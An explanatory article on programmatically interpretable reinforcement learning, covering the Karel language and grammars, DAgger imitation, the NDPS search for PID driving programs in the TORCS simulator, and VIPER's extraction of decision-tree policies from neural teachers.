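# Programmatically interpretable reinforcement learning: policies written as programs in a designed language

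## Policies, programs and grammars

Programmatically interpretable reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning that searches for the behaviour of an agent, such as a simulated racing car or a robot on a grid, among programs in a small language designed for the kind of task at hand. The result is a short program with conditions, loops and actions, whereas most reinforcement learning today stores behaviour in the weights of a neural network, thousands or millions of numbers that mean nothing to a human reader. Verma, Murali and colleagues (2018) named the approach in *Programmatically Interpretable Reinforcement Learning*. They hoped that people could read the programs and that existing software-checking tools could prove things about them, and they expected a well-chosen language to help the behaviour carry over to situations outside training.

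The field is small. Saulières (2026), in *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, lists 88 works that represent an agent's behaviour in an interpretable form. Eight of them use programs, while 27 use decision trees, which are branching sets of yes-or-no questions that end in an action. The two categories overlap, since a decision tree is also a program in a very simple language.

### Decision processes and return

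In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error. The standard setting is the Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a rule for how each action changes the state, and a reward, which is a number the agent receives after each step. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and the action. In many tasks the agent sees only part of the state, called its observation.

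A policy is a rule that maps what an agent observes, or has observed so far, to its next action. The return is the total reward that a policy collects in an episode, one run of the task from start to finish. Rajabpour, Aghakasiri and colleagues (2025), in *Common Benchmarks Undervalue the Generalization Power of Programmatic Policies*, write the goal in one line:

$$\pi^* = \arg\max_{\pi \in \Pi} \; \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{k=0}^{\infty} \gamma^k R_{k+1}\right]$$

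The sum is the return. $R_{k+1}$ is the reward that follows the action at step $k$, and $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a reward of 1 for the tenth action adds only about 0.39 to the return. $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over starting states and any randomness in the run, and $\Pi$ is the class of policies to search.

This field is distinctive only in its choice of the policy class $\Pi$. The class can be a neural network architecture, in which case each setting of the weights is one policy, called a neural policy. Deep reinforcement learning searches classes of this sort. $\Pi$ can also be the set of all programs in some language, so that each policy is a program, called a programmatic policy. The rest of the formula stays the same. If the language lacks the constructs a task needs, this limits the return that any search method can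 achieve.

### A small language for a small robot

A domain-specific language, or DSL, is a language made for one kind of task. The most common one in this literature is Karel, which Richard Pattis created in 1981 to teach programming. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2024) call it the field's de facto test bed in *Synthesizing Programmatic Reinforcement Learning Policies with Large Language Model Guided Search*. A Karel program controls a robot on a grid with walls. The robot can step forward, turn left or right, and put down or pick up markers. It senses only whether the neighbouring squares are free and whether a marker lies under it.

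A grammar defines which texts count as programs. It has four parts: placeholder symbols, the final words of the language, rules for replacing placeholders, and a symbol to start from. A cut-down grammar for Karel fits in four lines, with capital letters for the placeholders and a bar between alternatives:

```
P ::= run { S }
S ::= while (B) { S }  |  if (B) { S }  |  S ; S  |  A
B ::= frontIsClear  |  markersPresent  |  noMarkersPresent
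A ::= move  |  turnLeft  |  turnRight  |  putMarker  |  pickMarker
```

To derive a program, start from P and keep replacing placeholders until none remain:

```
P
run { S }
run { while (B) { S } }
run { while (frontIsClear) { S } }
run { while (frontIsClear) { S ; S } }
run { while (frontIsClear) { if (B) { S } ; S } }
run { while (frontIsClear) { if (markersPresent) { S } ; S } }
run { while (frontIsClear) { if (markersPresent) { putMarker } ; S } }
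run { while (frontIsClear) { if (markersPresent) { putMarker } ; move } }
```

(The last two lines each apply two rules at once, from S to A and from A to an action.) A syntax tree records these replacements. Its root is `run`, the loop is below that, and the loop branches into its condition and its body, which splits into the `if` and the `move`. Search methods usually edit the tree instead of the text, because swapping one branch for another that the grammar permits there always leaves a valid program.

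This program solves TopOff, a task from *Learning to Synthesize Programs as Interpretable and Generalizable Policies* (Trivedi, Zhang and colleagues, 2021). The robot must add a marker to every square of the bottom row that already has one, leave the other squares unchanged, and finish on the rightmost square. For example, the row might have five squares with markers on squares 2 and 4, and the robot might start on square 1, facing right.

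| Square | Front clear? | Marker here? | What the robot does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | no | move |
| 2 | yes | yes | putMarker, then move |
| 3 | yes | no | move |
| 4 | yes | yes | putMarker, then move |
| 5 | no | no | stops |

Six actions solve the task, and the same program would handle a row of a hundred squares.

On square 2, the robot senses a free square ahead and a marker below both before and after it puts down its marker, yet its next action is different because execution has moved to another place in the program. Carvalho, Tjhia and Lelis (2024), in *Reclaiming the Source of Programmatic Policies*, treat the pointer to the current place in the program as the policy's internal state, a small memory that loops and sequences provide automatically. A rule based only on the current observation would either never add a marker on square 2 or keep adding markers there forever.

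### How fast the space grows

Five actions alone can form 5^10, or 9,765,625, sequences of ten actions. A computer that tests a million programs a second would get through them in about ten seconds.

Conditions and loops make it impractical to try every program. The full research version of Karel has five perceptions, each of which can be negated, which makes ten conditions. It also has an if-else and a `repeat` that takes a number from 0 to 19. With one action in each body or branch, there are 50 `while` statements, 50 `if` statements, 100 `repeat` statements and 250 if-else statements. Adding the five bare actions makes 455 possible statements, so there are roughly 3.8 × 10^26 programs that chain ten of them. The same computer would need about twelve trillion years to try them all. Many of these programs behave alike, but identifying them takes some analysis, and the count still leaves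 out nested loops.

Researchers limit the size of the programs they search. Following Trivedi and colleagues, Carvalho and colleagues limit programs to 45 symbols and syntax trees to a height of four. A sketch restricts the search further by fixing the program's general shape in advance. Even so, Liu and colleagues report that the best methods for Karel as of 2024 ran tens of millions of programs to find a good one. They add that search time grows exponentially with the complexity of the language. A richer language raises the highest return a program can achieve, but it also slows the search.

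### Why one token can ruin a program

The size of the program space would be manageable if programs could be improved gradually, much as neural networks can. Changing a network weight from 0.700 to 0.701 usually shifts the behaviour a little, so a training algorithm can estimate the gradient, the direction in which small changes to all the weights raise the return, and adjust the weights in that direction.

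Changing one token of the TopOff program, from `markersPresent` to `noMarkersPresent`, makes the robot put down a marker on square 1, which is empty. Trivedi and colleagues set the return to 0 as soon as a marker lands in a wrong place, to stop agents from scattering markers everywhere, so the return falls from 1 to 0. There is no intermediate program between the two versions, so there is no gradient to measure. Changing `if` to `while` instead makes the robot stay on square 2, adding markers until the episode runs out. Other edits have no effect on behaviour. For example, using a repeat loop to run `move` twice does the same thing as writing `move` two times. A small edit can therefore change the return sharply or not at all. Gradients do help in languages that contain numerical constants or consist wholly of differentiable parts, but they can't be used in a language with loops such as Karel's.

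The remaining option is to try edits and keep the good ones, and hill climbing is the simplest way to do this. In Carvalho and colleagues' version, the algorithm picks a random node in the program's syntax tree and replaces one of the branches below it with a new one generated from the grammar's rules. It draws up to 250 such neighbours, moves to one with a higher return, and stops when it finds none. The search can get stuck at a local maximum, a program that beats all its neighbours but is still poor. In DoorKey, one of the harder Karel tasks, picking up a key in the first room earns 0.5 and opens a door, and reaching a goal in the second room earns another 0.5. A program that picks up the key and then wanders already earns half the reward, and to earn more, a single edit must add most of the behaviour needed to reach the goal.

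### Learning from a teacher

Verma and colleagues found that local search on the return alone worked poorly for them. They instead trained a neural network using gradients, then searched for a program that chose the same actions. This network is called the teacher, or in many papers the oracle. Matching the teacher is an easier target because the program's action can be compared with the teacher's at every step. The return adds up rewards over a long run, so the effect of an early mistake may appear only much later, with nothing to mark that mistake as the cause.

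Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, explain why imitation fails when the learner is simply fitted to recordings of its teacher. The learner's own actions determine what it sees next. One mistake can carry it into a state that the teacher never visited, where the recordings don't show what to do and it is likely to err again. If the learner errs with probability ε on the teacher's states, its total loss over T steps can exceed the teacher's by the order of T²ε. For an error rate of 1% and a run of 100 steps, the bound comes to 100, which allows a mistake on every step.

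Their remedy is DAgger, short for dataset aggregation, and several methods for finding programs build on it:

1. The teacher performs the task, and a first learner fits the recorded states and actions.
2. The learner performs the task itself, mistakes included.
3. The teacher labels each state that the learner reached with the action it would have taken there.
4. These labels join all the earlier data, a new learner fits the whole collection, and the process returns to step 2.

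After a set number of rounds, the procedure keeps the learner that performs best on fresh runs. With enough rounds, the extra loss stays within about uTε, where ε is now the error of the best available policy on the accumulated data and u is the largest loss that one wrong action can cause if the teacher takes over immediately afterwards. When recovery is easy, u is small and the extra loss grows in proportion to T, but u can be as large as T when a single mistake is fatal, and the method then loses its advantage.

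Two games show the difference between copying a teacher and using DAgger. In Super Tux Kart, a racing game, Ross and colleagues had a human steer around a track that floats in space. Recording more laps did not improve the learner that only copied them, because the laps were nearly all alike and none showed how to recover from an error. With DAgger, the kart stopped falling off the track after 15 rounds of one lap each. In Super Mario Bros., the teacher was a planning algorithm that always jumped well before an obstacle. The copying learner often got stuck against obstacles because it had never seen an example of getting free. With DAgger, the learner also got stuck in the early rounds, but it learned to jump because the teacher labeled those states.

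The ε in the bound is the error of the best policy in the class. When the policies are programs, ε includes the error from any part of the teacher's behaviour that the language cannot express, and running more rounds does not reduce that error. The proof also assumes that the learner fits its data with a strongly convex loss, which a search through discrete programs does not guarantee.

### Where the idea came from

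Reinforcement learning used programs well before it used deep networks. In 1997 Ron Parr and Stuart Russell proposed hierarchies of abstract machines, in which a programmer writes part of a policy as a set of simple controllers. *Discovering Temporal Structure* (Klissarov, Bagaria and colleagues, 2025) describes four kinds of state in such a machine, in which it acts, calls another machine, stops and returns control, or makes a choice. Thomas Dietterich explains in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with the MAXQ Value Function Decomposition* that the programmer puts a choice state wherever he or she does not know what the agent should do, and the agent learns what to do there.

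David Andre and Russell followed in 2000 with a programmable version, and this line of work became known as partial programming. According to *Adaptation-Based Programming in Haskell* (2011), ALisp, which put choice points into ordinary Lisp code, soon replaced their first language. As *A compact, hierarchical Q-function decomposition* (2012) explains, an environment and a partial program together form a new decision process whose actions may last several steps, and each policy for that process corresponds to one way of completing the program. Ordinary reinforcement learning can therefore fill the gaps, though a person still writes the rest of the program.

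Genetic programming removed the need for a person to write the program. John Koza's 1992 book *Genetic Programming* described how to evolve whole programs, including controllers, by random variation and selection. The edit used by Carvalho and colleagues, which cuts out part of a program and regrows it, comes from this work. Genetic programming needed neither a teacher nor a gradient, but small edits to a program could still change its performance abruptly.

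By 2018 deep reinforcement learning had beaten a world champion at Go, but its policies were large neural networks. Verma and colleagues saw this as an obstacle to safety-critical use, because it is hard to interpret such networks or check that they always respect a given property. They used a network as a teacher to produce a policy written as a program, and tested the approach mainly on a simulated race car.

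## 2018: Searching for a program that imitates a neural driver

Verma and colleagues ran their main experiments in TORCS (The Open Racing Car Simulator), a free racing game that AI researchers often use as a test bed. *Simulated Car Racing Championship* (Loiacono, Cardamone and Lanzi, 2013) describes an interface to the game that sends a driver sensor readings about every 20 milliseconds and waits for an action. Verma and colleagues' drivers received 29 readings and set the accelerator and the steering. *300 lines of python code to demonstrate DDPG with Keras* (yanpanlau, 2016) presents an open-source neural driver that also takes 29 inputs: 19 range finders that measure the distance to the edge of the track, three speeds of the car, four wheel speeds, the car's angle to the track, its position across the track, and the engine speed.

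### Histories, a language and a sketch

These readings don't reveal the whole state of the race, such as the shape of the track beyond the next bend. Verma and colleagues therefore start from a partially observable Markov decision process, which adds two things to the ordinary kind: a set of possible observations, and a rule giving the probability of each observation in each state. A single observation can be too little to act on. One reading of the engine speed doesn't show whether the engine is speeding up, but two readings do. Their policies take the whole history as input, which is the sequence of observations and actions so far:

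$$h = o_0, a_0, o_1, a_1, \ldots, a_{k-1}, o_k$$

The policy language has constants, variables, basic operators such as addition and comparison, and two functions for reading histories, `peek` and `fold`. `peek(x, i)` returns one entry of a history, so `peek(x, -1)` is the latest reading and `peek(x, -2)` the one before it. `fold` combines the entries of a sequence with some operation, so `fold(+, x)` adds them up. Histories grow as the car drives, so `fold` uses only a fixed number of recent entries, five in the TORCS experiments. A type system rejects programs that make no sense, such as one that reads beyond the end of the history.

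This language contains far too many programs to search, so the designer supplies a sketch, here a narrower grammar that leaves parts of the program open. Programmatically interpretable reinforcement learning (PIRL) is the problem of finding the program with the highest expected return among those the sketch permits.

### PID controllers

The TORCS sketch rests on a standard device of control engineering, the proportional-integral-derivative (PID) controller. It keeps a measured quantity near a target, as cruise control does with a car's speed. If $\epsilon$ is the target and $o_t$ the latest reading, the version in the sketch computes

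$$u_t = c_1(\epsilon - o_t) + c_2\sum_{j=t-4}^{t}(\epsilon - o_j) + c_3(o_{t-1} - o_t)$$

The first term is proportional to the present error. The second sums recent errors, which in a full PID controller corrects persistent errors. The third responds to the rate of change, easing off the accelerator when the reading is already rising quickly. The constants $c_1$, $c_2$ and $c_3$, called gains, set the weight of each term.

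In the sketch, a program is either one such controller or an if-then-else that chooses between smaller programs of the same kind:

```
C ::= c1 * P + c2 * I + c3 * D
E ::= C  |  if B then E else E
```

P, I and D are the three terms of the formula. B is a condition that compares a weighted sum of the latest sensor readings with zero, or several such conditions joined by "and" or "or". The designer has decided that the car will switch between PID controllers. The search must find which sensors the controllers use, what their gains are, and when to switch.

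### One program, evaluated by hand

The search produced this acceleration program on Aalborg, the harder of the two training tracks (the sensor names are slightly shortened here):

```
if   (0.001 - peek(TrackPos, -1) > 0) and (0.001 + peek(TrackPos, -1) > 0)
then 3.97  * peek(0.44 - RPM, -1)
   + 0.01  * fold(+, 0.44 - RPM)
   + 48.79 * (peek(RPM, -2) - peek(RPM, -1))
else 3.97  * peek(0.40 - RPM, -1)
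   + 0.01  * fold(+, 0.40 - RPM)
   + 48.79 * (peek(RPM, -2) - peek(RPM, -1))
```

`RPM` is the engine speed. *gym_torcs.py*, a Python interface to the simulator, divides it by 10,000. If Verma and colleagues used the same scale, the target of 0.44 means 4,400 revolutions per minute. `TrackPos` is the car's position across the track, with 0 on the centre line and 1 or −1 at the edges. The two branches differ only in their target, which is 0.44 when the car is almost exactly on the centre line and 0.40 otherwise.

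Suppose the last five engine-speed readings are 0.392, 0.394, 0.396, 0.398 and 0.400, so the engine is slowly speeding up.

| Term | On the centre line (target 0.44) | Elsewhere (target 0.40) |
|---|---|---|
| Proportional | 3.97 × 0.040 = 0.1588 | 3.97 × 0 = 0 |
| Integral | 0.01 × 0.220 = 0.0022 | 0.01 × 0.020 = 0.0002 |
| Derivative | 48.79 × (−0.002) = −0.0976 | 48.79 × (−0.002) = −0.0976 |
| Sum | 0.0634 | −0.0974 |
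| Accelerator | about 6% | 0% |

The accelerator value ranges from 0 to 1, so the simulator sets the negative sum to 0. For the same engine readings, the car gets a little power on the centre line and none elsewhere.

The integral term hardly matters here. It sums only five readings, which cover about a tenth of a second, so it cannot build up over time as it would in a full PID controller. When the engine speed is steady, the program's output is about 4.02 times the present error (3.97 plus five times 0.01). If the car needs 10% power to hold its speed, the engine settles near 0.375, below the target of 0.40.

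The condition is also very narrow. On a track ten metres wide, a position within 0.001 of zero is within 5 millimetres of the centre line. A moving car would meet it only briefly, except perhaps on a long straight once the steering has settled.

The companion program for steering is a single PID controller with no condition. Its target for `TrackPos` is 0, and its gains are 0.97, 0.05 and 49.98. If the car has stayed a tenth of the way from the centre line to one edge for five readings, the output is 0.97 × 0.1 + 0.05 × 0.5 = 0.122 towards the centre, or about 12% of full lock. Loiacono and colleagues give full lock as 0.367 radians, so the front wheels turn by about 2.6 degrees.

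### Neurally directed program search

Verma and colleagues called their search method neurally directed program search, or NDPS. It goes through these steps:

1. Train a neural network to drive. This is the teacher.
2. Let the teacher drive one lap, and record the sensor readings and its actions.
3. Choose a starting program. The method lists templates, which are programs with blanks in place of their constants, and takes shorter ones first. It fills the blanks so that each program imitates the teacher, runs a pool of the closest imitations on the track, and keeps the one with the highest return.
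4. Let the current program drive a lap. For every set of readings it meets, ask the teacher what it would have done, and add the answers to the data.
5. Generate similar programs. The method replaces the current program's constants with blanks, cuts out some parts and regrows them from the sketch's rules, then fills the blanks again.
6. Take the program closest to the teacher on all the data so far, and run it to measure its return. If the return has risen, go back to step 4. If not, stop and output the previous program.

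For step 1 they used an algorithm called Deep Deterministic Policy Gradient, or DDPG, which trains two networks side by side. The actor turns sensor readings into actions, and the critic estimates the return that each action will lead to. The critic's gradients show how to adjust the actor. Rajabpour and colleagues give the reward as

$$r = V\cos\theta - |V\sin\theta| - V|d|$$

where $V$ is the car's speed, $\theta$ its angle to the track and $d$ its distance from the centre line. The car earns reward for driving forwards and loses some for moving sideways or straying from the centre. yanpanlau adopted a reward of this kind because training was unstable when the reward was forward speed alone. He thought that the car had been learning to accelerate hard and run straight off the track.

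In steps 3 and 6, NDPS measures closeness by the total difference between a program's actions and the teacher's over all recorded histories. If the teacher would set the accelerator to 0.10 where the program sets it to 0.063, that moment adds 0.037 to the total. NDPS fills the blanks using Bayesian optimisation, which tries a few values for the constants, fits a statistical model of how the total difference depends on them, and uses the model to choose which values to try next. It suits problems where the formula has no convenient gradient and there are only a few numbers to find.

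Steps 2 and 4 follow DAgger, but NDPS uses imitation only to propose programs. It uses the return to choose where the search starts and when it stops, so the final program may not be the one that imitates the neural driver most closely.

Once the search is over, the program drives without the network. Puiutta and Veith (2020), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, class the method as intrinsically interpretable because the program people read is the policy itself. Many other methods keep the network as the policy and build a second, simpler model to explain it. The program drives quite differently from the network and doesn't explain how the network drove.

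### Lap times with and without each part

Verma and colleagues trained on CG-Speedway-1, an easy track, and on Aalborg. They compared the full method with versions that each lacked one part, and gave every search twelve hours to find a program that could finish the race.

| Driver | Lap, easy track | Reward per step | Lap, Aalborg | Reward per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural teacher | 0:54.27 | 118.39 | 1:49.66 | 71.23 |
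| NDPS program | 1:01.56 | 115.32 | 2:38.87 | 54.91 |
| Without conditionals | 1:01.60 | 115.25 | 2:45.13 | 52.81 |
| Without a teacher | 2:07.09 | 58.72 | none in 12 hours | – |
| Without the added histories | none in 12 hours | – | none in 12 hours | – |
| Without the sketch | none in 12 hours | – | none in 12 hours | – |

The program takes 13% longer than the teacher to complete a lap on the easy track and 45% longer on Aalborg. Its reward per step on the easy track is still within 3% of the teacher's. The reward also penalizes sideways movement and leaving the centre line, so a slower driver can nearly match a faster one by moving sideways less and staying closer to the centre.

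The search did much better with a teacher. Without one, it found nothing on Aalborg in twelve hours, and its best program on the easy track took twice as long to complete a lap. But when the search kept only the histories from the teacher's own lap (step 2) and skipped step 4, it failed even on the easy track, where the search without a teacher had succeeded. Ross and colleagues had already described this kind of failure for copying in general.

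Conditionals, by contrast, made almost no difference on the easy track, where the program without them was 0.04 seconds a lap slower. Verma and colleagues treated laps within a second of each other as equivalent, because different starting positions alone can produce such a gap, and in those cases their search preferred the program with fewer `if` statements. Under that rule, the search would have chosen the program without conditionals if it had produced both. The condition in the published easy-track program is even narrower than the one for Aalborg, requiring the car to be within 0.0001 of the centre, or half a millimetre on a ten-metre track. On Aalborg the version with conditionals was about six seconds faster. The condition may explain some of that difference, but the two programs also came from separate searches, which may have produced different gains.

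These figures come from only three trained models, according to Rajabpour and colleagues, and DDPG results vary a great deal from one run to the next. In *Imitation-Projected Programmatic Reinforcement Learning*, which introduced a successor to NDPS called PROPEL, Verma, Le and colleagues (2019) repeated the experiment with 25 random seeds on each of five tracks. The neural driver crashed in 24% of runs on its easiest track, 40% on Aalborg, and 92% on Alpine-2. On each track, the NDPS programs crashed in exactly the same share of runs as the neural driver, which suggests that when the teacher failed to learn a track, the program that imitated it failed too. The median NDPS lap on Aalborg was 163 seconds, close to the 159 seconds in the 2018 experiment.

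Verma and colleagues also tried NDPS on three small control tasks with only two or three possible actions. On these tasks they compared Bayesian optimisation with an SMT solver, a tool that decides whether a logical formula over numbers can be satisfied. The solver searched for constants that reproduce as many of the teacher's actions as possible.

| Task | Neural teacher | Program, SMT solver | Program, Bayesian optimisation | Score that counts as solved |
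|---|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole (balance a pole on a cart) | 197.53 | 183.15 | 143.21 | 195 |
| MountainCar (rock a weak car up a hill) | −84.73 | −108.06 | −143.86 | −110 |
| Acrobot (swing a two-part arm upwards) | −63.17 | −84.16 | −127.21 | – |

The solver found better constants on all three tasks, but it scaled too poorly to use on the race car, where actions are continuous. Even with the solver, the program did worse than the teacher on all three tasks, so the loss on Aalborg was not specific to racing. The program reached the official threshold only on MountainCar.

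### Steering and blocked sensors

The programs did better on two other measures. The first was how widely the steering varied over a race. Its standard deviation was 0.13 for the program and 0.60 for the neural driver on the easy track, and 0.25 and 0.90 on Aalborg. Steering runs from −1 to 1, so 0.90 is close to the maximum of 1, which a driver would reach by spending half its time at full left lock and half at full right. A plot of part of the easy-track race shows the network's steering changing abruptly, which standard deviation doesn't measure, while the program's stays near the middle. The programs drove more slowly, which may account for some of the difference. Verma and colleagues also formally proved a limit on how far the program's steering can change from one step to the next when the car's position has been nearly constant.

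For the second measure, they blocked the engine-speed and track-position sensors at random during the race, so a driver often got no reading from them. They chose these two because the programs depend on them. This made the test harder for the programs, which had no other inputs, than for the network, which still had 27 working sensors.

| Chance that a sensor is blocked | Program, easy track | Network, easy track | Program, Aalborg | Network, Aalborg |
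|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1,976 m | 21 m | 1,477 m | 71 m |
| 90% | 200 m | 17 m | 287 m | 20 m |

The distances are how far each driver got before crashing. The program drove much farther in every case, although at 50% it completed only a little over half of Aalborg's 2,588 metres. The network was presumably not trained with missing readings, and its actions depended on all 29 inputs, so losing two of them could disrupt all its actions. A network trained with random gaps might have done better, but the experiment did not include one. The results show that these programs were more robust than this particular network, but not whether programs in general are.

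The programs also finished laps on four unfamiliar tracks where the neural driver crashed. Rajabpour and colleagues later attributed this to the programs' slower driving.

### How much the designer already knew

The published programs for Aalborg contain ten numbers in total. The accelerator program has three gains, two targets and a threshold, and the steering program has three gains and a target. The teacher had three layers of 600 nodes, with about 720,000 weights between those layers alone if they were fully connected. Ten numbers were enough because the sketch already specified the structure of a good controller.

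A car with a simple PID controller can get round a track without any learning. In *Control Regularization for Reduced Variance Reinforcement Learning*, Cheng, Verma and colleagues (2019) built controllers similar to those of the 2018 sketch as a starting point for a different method, and noted that controllers of this type can complete a lap but perform below the optimum. The 25-seed experiment from 2019 included a simple hand-made PID controller, so it can be used to measure the difference. The table gives median lap times in seconds, with the share of runs that crashed in brackets.

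| Track | Hand-made PID | NDPS program | Neural teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| G-Track | 312.92 (0%) | 108.25 (24%) | 78.82 (24%) |
| Aalborg | 244.19 (0%) | 163.25 (40%) | 101.06 (40%) |
| Alpine-2 | 402.89 (0%) | no median (92%) | no median (92%) |

Learning closed 87% of the gap between the hand-made controller and the teacher on G-Track, and 57% on Aalborg. The search therefore made the controller much faster, but it didn't improve reliability, since the hand-made controller never crashed on any of the five tracks, including the two where most of the learned drivers crashed.

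Some of the car's speed may also be due to the designer, who may have set the target engine speed by hand. Lap time depends heavily on this target, which is 0.40 or 0.44 in the Aalborg program and 0.60 or 0.64 in the program for the easy track. The 2018 paper describes the target in its sketch as a known constant, but the 2019 paper counts it among the values that its method learns.

The search also left much of the sketch unused. Conditions could include any of the 29 sensors, and Verma and colleagues allowed up to five nested `if` statements. A program could therefore have slowed down before a bend by lowering its target speed when the range finders showed the edge of the track close ahead. The published driving programs use no range finders. They correct the steering only after the car has begun to drift, so they have to go slowly enough for late corrections to work. This probably explains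 much of the time they lost on the bends of Aalborg.

Neither paper compares its programs with a PID controller that an experienced engineer has tuned for speed, so it is hard to tell whether training the neural teacher revealed anything about driving these tracks that an engineer would have missed in an afternoon of manual tuning.

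## 2018: Extracting decision trees from neural policies with VIPER

NDPS needed a sketch in which the designer had already laid out most of a good driving program. In *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018) used decision trees, a policy language that assumes almost nothing about the task. They wanted policies that existing solvers could check for safety, so they developed VIPER, which turns a trained network into a tree. A later section covers what they proved. In *Making Teams and Influencing Agents*, Chen, Milani and colleagues (2025) list subsequent applications of VIPER to traffic signals, autonomous vehicles and robots.

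### Decision trees as policies

The whole language fits in one line of grammar:

```
E ::= if x <= c then E else E  |  A
```

Here x is one of the numbers the agent observes, c is a constant and A is an action. Each test is an internal node of the tree and each action is a leaf, so a tree with K leaves has 2K − 1 nodes. To choose an action, the agent starts at the top and follows one branch at each test until it reaches a leaf. In CartPole, the agent observes the cart's position and speed and the pole's angle and rate of turning, and it pushes the cart left or right. A three-node tree has one test, such as whether the pole leans past some angle, and two leaves that give the direction to push for each answer.

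The standard algorithm for fitting a decision tree to labelled examples is CART (classification and regression trees). It tries every feature and threshold, keeps the split that leaves the labels on each side least mixed, and then repeats the process on each side. It often finds a good tree, but it never revises an earlier split, so it can't guarantee the best one.

Reinforcement learning provides only a return, not labels, and decision trees are as hard to improve from a return as Karel programs are, because they offer no useful gradient and the number of possible trees grows rapidly with depth. Marton, Grams and colleagues (2024) also point out in *Mitigating Information Loss in Tree-Based Reinforcement Learning via Direct Optimization* that changing a split near the top can send observations down entirely different paths. The policy then visits different states, and the lower splits may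 no longer suit them.

Bastani and colleagues tried one direct method, fitted Q iteration, which retrains a tree policy at every step. After 200,000 practice runs of cart-pole it had reached a return of 104.3 out of 200. (Researchers have since found ways to train trees with gradients, or to compute the best small tree for a small task, as later sections describe.)

In DAgger, the teacher labels states with actions, and CART can fit a decision tree to those labels. But DAgger treats all disagreements with the teacher alike. A small tree cannot match the teacher in every state, so its return depends on the states where its actions differ from the teacher's.

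### Pricing a mistake

Many teachers can supply more than an action. A deep Q-network, for example, estimates the return that would follow from each possible action. Let $V(s)$ be the return the teacher collects from state $s$ onwards, and let $Q(s,a)$ be the return if the agent takes action $a$ once in $s$ and the teacher takes over afterwards. Bastani and colleagues define the loss of a student policy $\pi$ in state $s$ as

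$$\ell(s,\pi) = V(s) - Q(s,\pi(s))$$

The loss is zero when the student picks the teacher's action. Otherwise it is the reward lost through that one deviation, which is negative if the student's action is better than the teacher's.

These prices add up exactly. By definition, $Q(s_t,a_t)$ is the reward $R(s_t)$ plus the average of $V(s_{t+1})$. Summing the loss over a run of $T$ steps that the student controls therefore gives, on average,

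$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\big[V(s_t) - R(s_t) - V(s_{t+1})\big] = V(s_0) - \sum_{t=0}^{T-1} R(s_t)$$

Each intermediate $V$ appears once with a plus and once with a minus, so these terms cancel, and $V(s_T)$ is zero because the run is over. On the right, the first term is the teacher's return and the second is the student's, so the total loss equals the teacher's return minus the student's. This lemma holds for any policy, including a tree.

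CART can't minimise this loss directly, since it only sees whether a label is right or wrong. Bastani and colleagues therefore replace the price of the student's actual mistake with the price of the worst possible one:

$$\tilde\ell(s) = V(s) - \min_a Q(s,a)$$

This weight depends only on the state. It is large in what they call critical states, where a wrong action can lose much of the remaining reward, and close to zero where every action gives about the same return.

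### An example with one critical state

Bastani and colleagues use a small task to illustrate the difference between counting errors and measuring how much reward each one loses. In this version, a run lasts up to 30 steps. Nineteen states stand in a row, from $s_{-9}$ to $s_9$, and the agent starts in the middle, at $s_0$. Going down from $s_{-8}$ leads to a reward of 30, while reaching $s_9$ gives 29.5 (with their constant α set to 0.5). Either reward ends the run. The leftmost state, $s_{-9}$, is a dead end that gives no reward.

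| Policy | Wrong decisions | Return | Return lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher (left eight times, then down) | 0 of 9 | 30 | 0 |
| Always left | 1 of 10 | 0 | 30 |
| Always right | 9 of 10 | 29.5 | 0.5 |

The policy that always goes left agrees with the teacher until $s_{-8}$, then moves past the reward and loses all of it. The policy that always goes right disagrees with the teacher nine times. The first eight wrong turns lose nothing, because at $s_8$ the larger reward is 17 steps away and 22 steps remain. The ninth, from $s_8$ into $s_9$, loses 0.5. The first policy has a far lower error rate, but the summed loss correctly ranks the second as better.

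VIPER's weight does worse here than the exact loss. In this task, an unavailable action ends the run with nothing, and "down" is unavailable in every state except $s_{-8}$, so the worst action loses 30 in every state where either policy goes wrong. The weighted error is 30 for the left-going policy and 270 for the right-going one, so the worse policy again has the lower error. If the minimum covers only available actions, the totals are 30 and 0.5, and the better policy has the lower error. A state with one disastrous action gets a high weight even if the student only confuses two harmless actions there.

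### What the bound saves

Bastani and colleagues use the name Q-DAgger for DAgger with the weighted loss. DAgger's bound of about $uT\varepsilon$ weights every error by $u$, the reward lost through the worst possible mistake. Q-DAgger's bound is about $T\varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ now includes the weights, so an error counts that much only in states where a mistake could lose that much reward.

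For example, suppose a run lasts 200 steps with one point per step, and a fall at the start would lose all 200 points. A student errs in 2% of its steps, always in states where the worst action loses 0.1 points. If we leave out smaller terms and count errors, DAgger's bound on the loss is 200 × 200 × 0.02 = 800 points, which is more than the 200 available. Q-DAgger's bound is 200 × 0.1 × 0.02 = 0.4 points. If the same errors fell in states where a mistake loses 200 points, both bounds would be 800.

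The theorem covers Q-DAgger with a convex loss, such as the hinge loss, for policies with adjustable numerical parameters. Decision trees have no such loss, so VIPER, the version for trees, runs CART in each round on all the data collected so far, which Bastani and colleagues call a heuristic. The theorem also requires a number of rounds that grows with the product of the squared horizon and the squared largest weight. In the example above, that product is 1.6 billion, before constants and logarithms, while VIPER ran 80 rounds on Pong.

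Later papers sometimes blur this distinction. Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *From Black Box to Executable Logic*, credits VIPER with a proven return bound for the tree student, but only the lemma carries over to trees, and it gives the return a given tree loses, not a way to find a good tree. In Garrido-Merchán's own results on a key-and-door task with 16,944 reachable states, weighting each disagreement by the return it actually lost made the bound tighter than the worst-case bound by a median factor of about 13,700.

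### The algorithm

VIPER takes a simulator, a teacher with its Q-values, a number of runs per round and a number of rounds.

1. Collect data as in DAgger: run the current policy (in the first round, the teacher), and add the states it visits, labelled with the teacher's actions, to the dataset.
2. Draw a new training set from the whole dataset, picking each labelled state with probability proportional to its weight $\tilde\ell(s)$.
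3. Fit a tree to this training set with CART. The tree becomes the current policy for the next round.
4. After the last round, test all the trees and return the best.

Without step 2, this procedure is DAgger. Resampling lets VIPER use CART unchanged. A state with a weight of 30 appears in the sample about 60 times as often as one with a weight of 0.5, so misclassifying it adds more errors, and CART favors splits that avoid them.

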